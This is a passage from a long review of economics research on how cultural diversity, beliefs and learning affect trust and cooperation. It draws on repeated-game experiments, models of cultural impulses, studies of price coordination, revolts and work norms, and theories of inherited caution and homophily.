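Beginners respond only weakly to the game's features. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the probability of another round from about 10 to 90 percent increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game. By their fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20 to 81 percent. The prospect of future rounds therefore seemed much less important in early experiments, where people played only one repeated game, than in later experiments.

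People also learn from the partners they have played. If a partner cooperates at the start of one game, a participant is about 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next, even though the next partner is usually someone else. The participant is another 6 points more likely to cooperate if the previous game lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people revise their beliefs about how many others cooperate. If so, a few early encounters could lead groups that start close to the threshold to behave very differently.

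### Groups of four and ten

Boczoń and colleagues tested the measure in larger groups. Each member earned $20 in a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Depending on the version, a person always earned either $9 or $1 more by defecting than by cooperating. If even one person defected, those who cooperated earned less. After each round, there was a 0.75 probability of another.

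In the $9 version, cooperating is worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that everyone else will cooperate. In a pair, a player must therefore be at least 33 percent sure of the other person. In a group of four, if the others decide independently, the player must be about 69 percent sure of each of them, since 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33. If the gain from defecting is lowered to $1, the required confidence in each person is 33 percent in a group of four and 69 percent in a group of ten.

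| Group size | Gain from defecting | Confidence needed in each other person (%) | Cooperation in the first round (%) | Cooperation in later rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33 | 50.3 | 45.0 |
| 4 | $9 | 69 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | $1 | 33 | 79.2 | 40.9 |
| 10 | $1 | 69 | 35.7 | 18.5 |

In later rounds, people cooperated about equally in the two situations that require 33 percent confidence, as the measure predicts. But in the first round, they were much more willing to try cooperating when they risked only $1, even though many of these attempts failed.

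Group size would not matter if people thought the others would all make the same choice. Boczoń and colleagues estimated how strongly participants expected the others' choices to be linked, on a scale from 0 (the others decide independently) to 1 (they all do the same). The best estimates were only 0.09 for the first round and 0.03 for later ones.

Shared cultural impulses should create such a link. If both actions are equally likely to be salient, a culture strength of 0.9 in Kets and Sandroni's model would correspond to about 0.39 on this scale for a group of four, and a strength of 0.6 to about 0.04. The participants therefore behaved as if they had only a weak common culture, and in the model, mixing two groups with weak cultures makes almost no difference. But the choices in this experiment were abstract, so people's shared culture gave them little guidance. Decisions about lending money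 or keeping a promise might produce a stronger link.

### Removing the doubt

The clearest evidence that doubt about what others will do reduced cooperation comes from an experiment that let people talk. In groups of four with a $9 gain from defecting, almost nobody cooperated without chat. When Boczoń and colleagues let the members chat before each game, with the same payoffs, at least 95 percent cooperated in the first round and about 80 percent in later rounds. Chatting might also have made people like each other more or feel bound by a promise, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of better information.

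Chat didn't help much when the incentives to cooperate were too weak. When the probability of another round was reduced to one half, cooperation was only just an equilibrium, and a player would need to be certain that all three others would cooperate. Even with chat, cooperation was then 30 percent in the first round and 4 percent in later rounds.

In another variation, only two members of a group of four had to cooperate for everyone to benefit. The groups succeeded in 26 percent of rounds, compared with 36 percent for pairs, even though both members of a pair had to cooperate. Each person in a group of four would rather have two of the others cooperate, and nobody knows who will.

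Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18 to 60 percent. When pairs became groups of four, cooperation stayed high for a while, then fell to 17 percent by the last game. Earlier experience therefore didn't keep participants in a bad equilibrium once conditions improved. But all participants had just received new instructions, so each knew that the others also had a reason to reconsider, and people in a distrustful town may get no such signal.

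### What people expect of their partners

None of this evidence measures beliefs directly. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 300 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. From the fifth game on, participants also estimated in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, and accurate estimates raised their chance of a bonus. For about half the participants, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another, which makes ρ about 0.19 for them.

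In this group, a little over 80 percent of people cooperated in the first round of the later games, about 11 percentage points more than participants expected on average. Among those who thought their partner was more than 50 percent likely to cooperate, 94 percent cooperated, compared with only 39 percent of those who put the chance below 50 percent. Everyone faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone can't explain this difference.

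Most people's strategies were close to the best reply to their own beliefs. About one in ten always defected, and they seem to have expected everyone else to do the same, although most partners started by cooperating. Another one in ten always cooperated, even though their own beliefs implied that they would earn more by defecting. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that these people may have cared about their partners' earnings.

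People still held different beliefs after playing. In 58 percent of cases, a person's first-round estimate differed by more than 20 percentage points from the cooperation rate they had experienced. People also tended to overestimate how many others played as they did. Those who used grim trigger thought about 80 percent of the others used it too, when the true share was 18 percent. Butler and colleagues found a similar false consensus among students in Rome.

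Participants stated their beliefs after choosing what to do in that round, so some may have reported beliefs that justified their choice. Aoyagi and colleagues also didn't vary the payoffs. Still, together with the pooled data, their results suggest that payoffs explain much of the difference in cooperation between games, and that beliefs explain much of the difference between people playing the same game.

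### Gas stations that learned to coordinate

Competing companies face a similar problem when they would all profit from higher prices but each could gain by undercutting the rest. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied 15 years of prices from every gas station in one urban market. Partway through, the stations moved over three years to a new pricing pattern with weaker competition and higher profit margins. The dominant companies led the move by changing their own prices first and trying out different patterns, which gave the others a focal point to follow.

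In *Learning to coordinate*, an earlier version of the study, Byrne and de Roos (2016) identified BP as the company behind the price experiments. The stations did not need an explicit agreement, because each could see the others' prices and work out what they would probably do next.

In Perth, Australia, the authorities allowed petrol stations to change their prices only once a day, hoping to help drivers shop around. According to UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne thinks this rule also helped the retailers. They had less to settle than retailers in Melbourne, who could change prices at any time and spent almost five years in a dispute over who would move when.

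The gas stations' history fits the idea that companies need shared expectations as well as an incentive to coordinate. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody recorded what the companies expected of each other, and other conditions may have changed over the 15 years.

### Needing more confidence or having less

Most of the experiments changed ρ, the confidence people need before cooperating, whereas cultural diversity would change how much confidence they have. The two are easy to confuse because economists use "strategic uncertainty" for both.

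The finding that people cooperate less when ρ is higher doesn't establish that they cooperate less when they know less about their partners. Raising ρ makes cooperation less attractive to everyone, whereas diversity in Kets and Sandroni's model makes people less certain of others' impulses, whether they expect cooperation or defection. With a culture strength of 0.9 and an even chance that cooperating is salient, someone with an impulse to defect expects 18 percent of others in a homogeneous society to have an impulse to cooperate. If half the population instead belongs to a group whose impulses are unrelated to this person's, the figure is 34 percent, the average of 18 and 50. If ρ is one-third, that is just enough to make this person cooperate.

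What people assume when they are unsure therefore matters. In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) asked participants how much money they would accept instead of their uncertain payoff from a stag hunt, and compared the answers with those for lotteries with the same prizes. Most participants were pessimistic about the stag hunt, and roughly as pessimistic about lotteries with unknown odds. On average, they did not particularly dislike depending on another person's decision.

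Diversity could reduce cooperation in more situations than Kets and Sandroni's model implies if people who can't predict what a partner will do tend to expect the worse outcome, instead of considering both outcomes equally likely. Testing this would require an experiment that pairs people with partners from their own and other cultures and measures their expectations before they play.

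## When does diversity help a society coordinate?

Uncertainty about what other people will do can help a group abandon an inefficient convention. Suppose a shared stag is worth 15 and a hare still guarantees 3, so stag is the better choice if more than 20 percent of the others will hunt it (ρ = 0.2). In a homogeneous valley with a culture strength of 0.9, a hunter with a hare impulse expects 18 percent of the others to hunt stag. Hunting stag is worth 2.7 on average at that rate, so he takes the hare. The result is inefficient lock-in, where nine in ten hunters take the hare whenever it is culturally salient, although they would get five times as much if they all hunted stag.

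In an evenly split valley with a cultural distance of 0.8, the same hunter expects 31 percent of the others to have a stag impulse. Hunting stag is now worth 4.6 to him, so he ignores his own impulse, and everyone hunts stag. Across the times when each animal is salient, hunters average 15 in the split valley and 7.65 in the homogeneous one.

Diversity moves people's expectations about a partner's choice toward 50–50, so it favors the action that is better against a partner equally likely to choose either. That action isn't always the one that leaves people better off when everyone chooses it. When a stag is worth only 4, everyone in the split valley hunts hare and gets 3, while hunters in the homogeneous valley average 3.14 despite their failed hunts. Similarly, diversity raised cooperation in repeated dealings only where initial trust was high.

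### How large a minority does it take?

When a stag is worth 15, a minority of 2.5 percent is enough to get everyone to hunt stag. The change happens in two steps, as it did when a small minority led everyone to give up on a stag worth 4. Minority members with a hare impulse switch to stag first, because they expect about 43 percent of the valley to hunt it. Majority members with a hare impulse then count the whole minority as stag hunters, so they expect just over 20 percent of the valley to hunt stag, and they switch too.

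In general, the better action wins everyone over if ρ is below two shares:

- the share of people that a minority member with the opposite impulse expects to choose it at first, (1 − β)(1 − Qout) + β(1 − Qin)
- the share that a majority member with the opposite impulse expects once the whole minority has switched, β + (1 − β)(1 − Qin).

As the minority grows, the first share falls and the second rises. They are equal when the minority share is

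β* = (Qin − Qout) / (2Qin − Qout).

With Qin at 0.82 and Qout at 0.564, β* is about 0.24, and both shares are 37.5 percent. In a valley with this mix, everyone hunts stag once a stag is worth more than 8, compared with 9.7 in the evenly split valley and 16.7 in the homogeneous one.

Kets and Sandroni call this share, β*, a critical mass. It is the share at which payoffs determine people's choices over the widest range of ρ. It is not a minimum, because a much smaller minority can be enough when the stakes are high, as when a stag is worth 15. β* also varies with culture strength, and would be only 3 percent if culture strength were 0.6 instead of 0.9. Under the model's assumptions, it is always below one-third.

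### When a small minority makes things worse

A minority too small to change the majority's behavior can only add to the confusion. Kets and Sandroni use a game in which people want to match each other and also to suit their circumstances. For example, employees might choose between an old practice, numbered 0, and a new one, numbered 1. Each loses the square of the gap between their own choice and the average choice, plus the square of the gap between their choice and the value that best suits business conditions. If that value is 0.65, each loses 0.12 when everyone uses the new practice and 0.42 when everyone uses the old one. Adopting the new practice is worthwhile for anyone who expects at least 35 percent of the others to adopt it.

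With the same two cultures as before, the average losses are as follows.

| Minority share | Who uses the new practice | Loss from not matching others | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People with an impulse to use it | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 10% | The whole minority, and majority members with an impulse to use it | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 25% | Everyone | 0 | 0.12 |
| 50% | People with an impulse to use it | 0.15 | 0.43 |

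When the minority makes up 10 percent of the society, it adopts the new practice but the majority still follows its impulses. If the old practice is salient for the majority, most of its members keep using it, and the minority no longer coordinates with them. At 25 percent, the majority follows the minority's lead. At 50 percent, both groups follow their impulses again, and these often differ.

Kets and Sandroni suggest that a nearly homogeneous organization might therefore put its minority employees together in one division. Suppose minority employees make up 10 percent of the organization and people need to match only others in their own division. Spreading the minority evenly across divisions gives an average loss of 0.38. If some divisions are instead 25 percent minority and the rest are homogeneous, the four in ten employees in the mixed divisions lose 0.12 and the others lose 0.36,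 an average of about 0.27. This calculation leaves out any harm from separating people by background.

Kets and Sandroni prove two general results about welfare, the total payoff people can expect. Both apply to linear games in which everyone has the same preferences and welfare is a convex quadratic function of the share choosing the higher action (here, the new practice). The advantage of everyone choosing that action over everyone choosing the other must also shrink as ρ rises.

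When ρ is close to one half, a homogeneous society does best, because neither action is clearly better and diversity mainly causes mismatches. Further from one half in either direction, some degree of diversity does at least as well as homogeneity. In the game about work practices, homogeneity is best when ρ is between 0.375 and 0.625.

The upper range can disappear, though. The stag hunt meets the stated conditions if the hare's value stays at 3 and only the stag's changes, but diversity never raises welfare in that game when ρ is between 0.5 and 0.82. This is because diversity in this range can only lead people to give up on stag, and hunters follow a stag impulse only when they expect more than 3 from it.

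Adding a very small minority to a homogeneous society always lowers welfare if ρ lies between 1 − Qout and Qout, here 0.436 and 0.564. If ρ is outside that range but still between 0.18 and 0.82, the effect depends on the worst share, which is the share of people choosing the higher action at which welfare is lowest. Adding the minority lowers welfare if the worst share differs from one half by at most ½(2*q* − 1)², which is 0.32 when *q* is 0.9. This condition holds when the culture is strong and lock-in doesn't do much harm. In the game about work practices, the worst share is 0.35, so the first few newcomers lower welfare. In the stag hunt with a stag worth 15, it is 0.1, so even the smallest minority raises welfare.

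Similarly, Kets and colleagues showed that a subsidy for investment can leave people worse off if it persuades only some of them to invest, because the investors then often meet people who haven't invested.

### Revolts against weak and strong regimes

In Kets and Sandroni's model of a revolt, a regime falls if the share of people attacking it reaches a threshold, *T*. Attackers gain *B* if the regime falls and lose *C* if it survives, while people who stay at home neither gain nor lose anything. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least ρ = *C*/(*B* + *C*). A regime is weak if *T* is below one half and strong if *T* is above it.

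Suppose the cultures are the same as before, and attacking and staying at home are equally likely to be salient for each group. In a homogeneous society, attacking is salient half the time, and when it is, nine in ten people have an impulse to attack. If people follow their impulses, any regime with a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 has a 50 percent chance of falling.

In an evenly split society, attacking is salient for both groups 30 percent of the time, for just one group 40 percent and for neither 30 percent. When only one group attacks, half the population takes part, which is enough to topple a weak regime but not a strong one. If people follow their impulses, a weak regime falls 70 percent of the time and a strong one 30 percent.

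People also take these odds into account. In the split society, someone with an impulse to attack thinks there is a 54 percent chance that attacking is salient for both groups. If ρ is 0.6, that chance is too low for anyone to attack a strong regime. Someone without that impulse still thinks there is a 46 percent chance that attacking is salient for at least one group. If ρ is 0.3, that is high enough for everyone to attack a weak regime.

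| ρ | Homogeneous society, any regime (% chance of falling) | Split society, weak regime (%) | Split society, strong regime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 0 |

(One sentence in the working paper gives diverse societies the better chance against a strong regime, but the proof shows the opposite.)

These results depend on the groups being the same size. With a 20 percent minority, a regime with a threshold between 0.26 and 0.74 falls if attacking is salient for the majority, whatever the minority does. At ρ = 0.5, the regime's chance of falling is 50 percent, the same as in a homogeneous society.

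If the model is right, a weak regime should want its people to become more alike, perhaps by promoting a national language, while a strong one should want to keep groups distinct. Kets and Sandroni cite earlier research on nation-building by weak regimes and divide-and-rule by strong ones, which fits both predictions. They also argue that rulers of diverse societies have more reason to spend on staying in power. In the split society with ρ at 0.5, a regime that becomes strong enough to survive a revolt by half the population cuts its risk of falling from 70 to 30 percent, but the same effort gains it nothing in the homogeneous society. The model leaves out differences in the policies groups want, which might also explain why rulers do these things.

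### Saudi men's views on working women

Kets and Sandroni also apply their model to conformism, in which people publicly go along with something they privately oppose. They predict more of it in homogeneous societies, where people have a clearer idea of what others are inclined to support. One of their examples is Saudi men's attitudes to women's employment.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men could earn money by guessing how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

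The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number. Each man could either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32 percent of the men who had heard the number chose the app, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. The wives of informed men were also more likely to have been to an interview (6 percent, compared with 1 percent). The sample was too small to show whether more wives had found work.

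In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in person outside the home for 20 percent more pay. The share choosing the in-person job rose from 18 to 33 percent when the company told the women beforehand how many young married men supported women working outside the home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirmed that people underestimate this support, though it found different patterns for questions about the effects on families.

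These experiments are strong evidence that mistaken beliefs can hold back a change most people favor. They don't show that diversity would help, because Bursztyn and colleagues did not compare the Saudi men with a more diverse group. They also point to a different cause from the one in Kets and Sandroni's model, where people already know each other's preferences and are unsure only of what others will do. Telling people about those preferences would change nothing in the model, but correcting the Saudi men's mistaken beliefs about each other's preferences changed what they did.

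Kets and Sandroni doubt that ignorance of other people's opinions can explain conformism in close communities, since neighbors should know each other's views better than strangers do. There is some support for this, because 92 percent of the roughly 1,500 men in a national survey guessed too low about strangers, while three-quarters of men were wrong about their own neighbors. But that still means most men misjudged their neighbors.

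Kets and Sandroni cite two studies as direct comparisons of homogeneous and diverse settings, one on racial segregation and one on drinking among college students from rural and urban high schools. They report more conformism in the homogeneous settings, but rural and urban schools differ in many ways besides diversity.

### Steel plants and company boards

Ichniowski and Shaw (1995), in *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, asked why many American steel plants kept outdated work practices. They collected monthly data on 36 production lines that finished the same kind of steel with similar equipment. Lines with a full set of newer practices, including teamwork, job rotation, training and job security, ran for about 94 percent of their scheduled time, compared with about 88 percent for lines with traditional practices. Switching from the old system to the new one would have earned a line roughly $173,000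 more a month, yet in January 1992 only 11 percent of the lines had the full set and 17 percent had none of the newer practices.

In Kets and Sandroni's view, a strong culture has locked workers into the wrong practices here. Suppose the new practices have only a 10 percent chance of being salient in a plant. With a culture strength of 0.9, a worker with an impulse to stick to the old ways expects 11 percent of the others to lean toward the new ones. With a strength of 0.6, the figure is 41 percent, so the worker would switch for a much smaller bonus. Kets (2021), in *Organizational Design*, similarly concluded that in teams whose members can shirk, a consistent culture makes it cheaper to motivate people when it favors work and more expensive when it favors shirking.

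But Ichniowski and Shaw explain the plants' behavior mainly by how hard it was to change. Managers had to find out which combinations of practices worked. Workers who had spent years taking orders from foremen had to learn to solve problems in teams, and might fear losing their jobs. Lines started since 1983 were much more likely to use the newer practices. Among older lines, closing part of the plant was more likely to bring change if the line had a new manager or an older workforce. New plants have new cultures, as Kets and Sandroni's account requires, but they also have workers with no old skills to replace. The study doesn't measure how diverse the workers were, so it can't show whether mixed crews changed more easily.

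To support the claim that small quotas can hurt a company even when larger ones would help, Kets and Sandroni cite three studies of women on company boards: Joecks, Pull and Vetter (2013), Chapple and Humphrey (2014), and Liu, Wei and Xie (2014). Unlike the Saudi and steel studies, research of this kind compares more and less mixed groups. But the mix is of gender, and men and women on the same board may well share a culture in the model's sense. More successful companies may also appoint more women. Even if performance first fell and then rose as women joined a board, this might be because the other directors ignore a lone woman but listen to three.

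## What would keep a society in low trust?

Kets and Sandroni prove that a diverse society can cooperate less than a homogeneous one with the same initial trust, *p*, but they only suggest that the gap lasts. In their model, a betrayal ruins one relationship but doesn't change the *p* with which people start their next one. For diversity to trap a society in low trust, *p* would have to fall after failed attempts at cooperation, which Kets and Sandroni think may happen.

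This suggestion doesn't cover the case where nobody tries to cooperate. In the harsher version of their example, where an exploited partner gets −1, cooperation starts when *p* reaches about 0.21 in the homogeneous society and 0.45 in the evenly split one. At *p* = 0.4, nobody in the split society tries to cooperate, so there are no failed attempts to learn from. How trust changes then depends on what people conclude from seeing no cooperation.

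### What people learn from each other's choices

Some invented learning rules, which are not part of Kets and Sandroni's model, show how much this matters. Suppose both societies start at *p* = 0.4 and everyone revises *p* after each step. Each step covers many relationships, so we can use averages.

People might update *p* to the share of the population they see opening with cooperation. As long as everyone follows their impulses, that share is 0.8*p* + 0.1. In the homogeneous society, *p* rises to 0.42, then 0.44, and continues toward 0.5. In the split society, nobody opens with cooperation, so *p* drops to zero and stays there.

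Alternatively, people might notice only which partnerships last. In the homogeneous society, the share of pairs in which both partners have an impulse to cooperate is 0.8*p* + 0.01. If people take that share as their new *p*, trust falls at every step, and by the fourth step it is too low for anyone to cooperate.

| Step | Homogeneous, people notice opening moves | Homogeneous, people notice lasting partnerships | Evenly split, either rule |
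|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

So the homogeneous society escapes the trap only if its members give credit for failed attempts. If they count only successes, diversity affects how soon trust collapses but not whether it does. In the milder version of the example, where an exploited partner gets 0, cooperation ends after three steps in the split society and after nine in the homogeneous one.

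The split society's trust also falls to zero only because people mistake inaction for unwillingness. At *p* = 0.4, 42 percent of its members have an impulse to cooperate but don't act on it. If an anonymous survey revealed those impulses and people took 42 percent as their new *p*, trust would pass 0.45 at the fourth step and cooperation would begin. (Statistically, they would have no reason to revise *p*, since 42 percent is exactly what a *p* of 0.4 implies.) The society can be stuck even if trust doesn't collapse. If people learn nothing when nobody tries to cooperate, *p* stays at 0.4, just short of what they need.

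### Parents who teach caution

In Guiso and colleagues' model, low trust persists because people who never try trusting others don't learn whether others are trustworthy. Putnam had suggested that northern Italians cooperate more than southerners because many northern cities governed themselves in the Middle Ages. Guiso and colleagues wanted to explain how the effects of that independence could have lasted more than 500 years after it ended.

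In the model, a person inherits a belief about strangers from her parents. As an adult, she can entrust her savings to a stranger, and she gets one more chance later in life. She doesn't know whether she lives in an honest society, where most strangers are trustworthy, or a dishonest one, where most are not. She can find out only by trusting a stranger, and doing so once is enough. Guiso and colleagues defend the assumption that she can't learn any other way by arguing that people who distrust others also distrust what others tell them.

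In the paper's numerical example, a trustworthy stranger returns 1.5 times the savings entrusted to them, and a cheat returns a tenth. In the honest society, 80% of strangers are trustworthy, compared with 10% in the dishonest society. The average return per unit entrusted is therefore *A* = 1.22 in the honest society and *B* = 0.24 in the dishonest one.

An adult gains from trusting if her belief that the society is honest is at least

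(1 − *B*) / (2*A* − *B* − 1) = 63 percent.

Parents apply a stricter test when they decide what to teach. They consider only the child's first attempt, perhaps because they would have to pay for the child's mistakes, and ignore the value of what the child would learn. Guiso and colleagues show that parents will encourage trust only if their own belief is at least

(1 − *B*) / (*A* − *B*) = 78 percent.

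A parent who is 70 percent sure that the society is honest will therefore teach her child to be more pessimistic than she is.

Suppose everyone initially thinks the two kinds of society are equally likely. Nobody trusts strangers, so nobody learns whether they are honest, and each generation passes its caution on to the next, even if the society is honest. Raising the trustworthy stranger's return from 1.5 to 1.65 doesn't change this, because the two thresholds fall only to 52 and 69 percent, still above 50. Once the return passes about 2.1, the parents' threshold falls below 50 percent and they begin to teach trust. Their children deal with strangers, discover that most are honest, and tell their own children. If the return then drops back to 1.5, the family keeps trusting because it has learned that most strangers are honest.

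This result also held when Guiso and colleagues simulated 40 generations of 100 people who each learned only from the strangers they dealt with, instead of learning the whole truth at once. With a return of 1.5, nobody ever trusted. When the return rose to 2 for ten generations, about as long as the Italian cities were independent, almost every family kept trusting after the return fell again. When the rise lasted only three generations, 19 percent of families eventually stopped trusting strangers. A smaller rise, to 1.6, left 36 percent of families outside the market even when it lasted 20 generations.

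The trap depends on trust being an all-or-nothing decision. Guiso and colleagues concede that people would learn the truth immediately if they could make very small trades or repeat them endlessly. They reply that a clever cheat behaves well until the stakes are high, and that people rarely get to repeat big decisions such as choosing a career or a spouse. This reply is fair for marriages and pensions, but less so for shopkeepers or neighbors, whom people can test at little risk.

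In Guido Tabellini's 2007 model, low trust can also last through voting. Parents pass on values instead of beliefs, and citizens who place little value on cooperation vote for weak law enforcement, which makes cooperation less worthwhile. Guiso and colleagues doubt that this explains low trust in Italy, where people had no elections for about 400 years.

### How well does the evidence support inherited caution?

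Guiso and colleagues tested their model on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether most people can be trusted. If children start out too cautious and learn from experience, trust should rise with age, and it rises by about 5 percentage points between the ages of 30 and 60. In countries with very low trust, people should learn less because they rarely risk trusting others, and trust rises with age only about half as fast there as in high-trust countries. But the survey compares people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so older people may be more trusting because they grew up in more trusting times.

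In a 2003 German survey that questioned parents and their adult children separately, children of trusting parents were more trusting, and the mother's answers mattered more than the father's. This is good evidence that trust runs in families. Guiso and colleagues also claim that parents teach more caution than they feel, because the constant in their statistical model is negative. This is weak evidence, because a negative constant means that children of two distrustful parents are less than 50% likely to be trusting, which would also happen if parents passed on their beliefs unchanged.

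An experiment casts more doubt on the Italian story. In *Was Banfield right?*, Aassve, Conzo and Mattioli (2018) had more than 1,000 people, representative of the Italian population in age, gender and income, play several games online for money. In a trust game much like the one Butler and colleagues ran in Rome, southerners sent about as much as northerners and expected about as much back. When playing in groups of four, they also contributed about as much to a common pool. The only clear difference was that southerners returned less in the trust game, mainly when their partner had sent a lot.

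We would expect the opposite from Guiso and colleagues' model, with similar honesty in both regions but different beliefs about it. People with a southern parent returned less wherever they lived, which supports part of their account because it suggests that families pass something on. But families seem to pass on a habit of returning less after a generous gesture, not a fear of strangers.

The experiment is inconclusive, partly because participants stated what they expected of a random partner. Southerners may still distrust people in their own town. Aassve and colleagues cite two earlier studies by Maria Bigoni and coauthors that did find differences in trust, cooperation or expectations, but one covered only four cities and the other only university students.

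Diversity plays no part in Guiso and colleagues' model. Even a completely homogeneous society can be trapped in low trust, so the model explains how low trust lasts but not why diverse societies would have less trust.

### Learning mostly from betrayals

Psychologists have tested the idea that people who don't trust others never find out that they were wrong. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of other people and asked whether they would trust each one in a game for money. PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports that the study had 120 participants, each with a stake of €7.50. Participants greatly underestimated how many people in the videos were trustworthy, even when accurate estimates earned them money.

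Some participants learned whether a person was trustworthy only if they had chosen to trust that person, as usually happens in life. They remained about as cynical as participants who learned nothing. Others learned about everyone, including the people they had chosen not to trust, and became less cynical. This directly supports the central assumption in Guiso and colleagues' model, since the groups differed only in the information they received.

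One-sided learning can also turn people against other groups in particular. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, pointed out that people avoid those who make a bad first impression on them, and so rarely get a chance to correct that impression. They do get a chance with neighbors, relatives and colleagues, because they keep meeting them even if they dislike them.

If four in five members of every group are honest, and people permanently avoid another group when the first member they meet cheats them, a fifth of people will end up avoiding that group. If the same people judge their own group by five encounters they can't avoid, only about 6 percent will be cheated in most of them. Outsiders therefore get a worse reputation than insiders, even though both are equally honest. This gives diversity a role that it lacks in Guiso and colleagues' model. The role depends on who meets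 whom, not on how well people can guess each other's impulses.

However, people sometimes trust strangers without expecting honesty. Research described by the University of Cologne (2026) found that people trust strangers far more readily than their expectations justify, apparently because open suspicion seems rude. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, likewise argue that self-interest explains only part of trust and that norms also drive it. Such politeness could help a society escape low trust, because even pessimists would sometimes trust a stranger and learn from the result. It can't help people who avoid strangers altogether.

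### Staying with one's own group

People may avoid outsiders because they find them harder to predict, even if they have never had a bad experience with them. Kets and Sandroni (2019), in *A belief-based theory of homophily*, used this difficulty to explain homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. Economists have usually explained it by assuming that people prefer their own kind.

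Suppose two people from the valley each get a prize of 1 if they make the same choice and nothing otherwise, and both follow their impulses. A person then gets 0.82 on average from meeting an insider and 0.564 from meeting an outsider, so they would give up as much as a quarter of the prize to meet an insider instead.

In an early version of the paper, circulated under the same title, Kets and Sandroni (2014) objected that models based on preferences can't be used to determine whether homophily makes people worse off. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, homophily has mixed effects. In the harsher version at *p* = 0.4, people in the split society can cooperate if they deal only with their own group. If they also learn from one another's opening moves, trust within both groups rises toward 0.5.

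That is still too low for cooperation between the groups. At *p* = 0.5, a person with an impulse to cooperate expects 56 percent of outsiders to share it, but needs to expect 67 percent before cooperating. Cooperation with known outsiders would start only at about *p* = 0.64. Each group could therefore become steadily more trusting internally without ever starting to deal with the other. Kets and Sandroni warn that distrust between groups may persist, and here it persists even though trust never falls.

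### Can diversity shake a group loose?

A much older model leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about diversity. In Huberman and Glance's *Diversity and Collective Action* (1993), members of a group repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a common project. A contribution costs 1 and produces 2.5, which the whole group shares equally. Members contribute if they think a large enough share of the group is contributing. That share is higher in larger groups, where each person has less influence. In one example, it is 25 percent in a group of six and 67 percent in a group of twelve.

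Suppose two cooperating groups of six merge. Everyone was contributing before, so everyone continues. But 7 percent of attempts to contribute fail, and occasionally so many fail at once that members think cooperation has collapsed. They then stop contributing, and it does collapse. In the simulations, this took about 5,000 steps on average.

Huberman and Glance then let the required share vary from member to member while keeping the average the same. The collapse now took only about 1,300 steps. Diversity shortens the time a group spends in a state that can't last. A group of twelve was bound to end up in mutual defection, so diversity sped up the collapse of cooperation. In a group small enough for cooperation to win in the long run, the same diversity would speed up the escape from mutual defection.

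Variety can also help cooperation spread in stages. Huberman and Glance simulated a group of twelve in which some members would contribute only if at least 13 percent of the others did, while other members required 47 percent or 80 percent. The least demanding members started to contribute, which led the next subgroup to contribute, and then the most demanding one. A group whose members all required 47 percent was almost as likely to end up in defection as in cooperation.

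This counts against the idea that diversity must prolong low trust, but mainly for small groups. The time a group needs to escape low trust grows exponentially with its size, so a town of thousands would wait practically forever unless cooperation started in smaller circles. Huberman and Glance recommend that organizations form small units of people with different beliefs. The diversity they study is also a difference in how much cooperation members require, not cultural distance, and nobody finds one member harder to predict than another.

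### Norms that resist persuasion

More recent models address why harmful norms survive. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2026) models people who choose how to treat their dealings with others, for example as a contest or as a chance for both sides to gain. The approaches they find more rewarding spread through the population. People who don't mind risk settle on norms that reward coordination. Risk-averse people can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, because they favor norms that protect them whatever the other side does. If they also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, they return to coordination.

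Mengesha and colleagues conclude that telling people to expect cooperation will fail where life is risky, since anyone who believes the message gets exploited. Insurance or a social safety net should work better because it makes cooperation less dangerous. They have not tested this prediction, and it is fragile because two kinds of caution have opposite effects in their model.

Kets and Sandroni's example gives the idea some support. Suppose the split society is stuck at *p* = 0.4 in the harsher version, and *p* doesn't change while nobody tries to cooperate. A scheme that compensates victims, so that they get 0 instead of −1, lowers the confidence people need in order to cooperate from 67 to 50 percent. Those with an impulse to cooperate then act on it. If others learn from their opening moves, *p* passes 0.45 after four steps, and cooperation can continue after the scheme ends. As in Guiso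 and colleagues' model, a temporary improvement has a permanent effect. But the scheme would come too late if trust had fallen below 0.18, and it would fail if people noticed only lasting partnerships, because *p* would keep falling.

In *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025) consider both what people do and what they say they believe. Their simplest case is two neighbors whose shared driveway is blocked by snow. Each would like the other to clear it, but would rather clear it alone than leave it blocked. People also value acting on their stated beliefs and agreeing with others.

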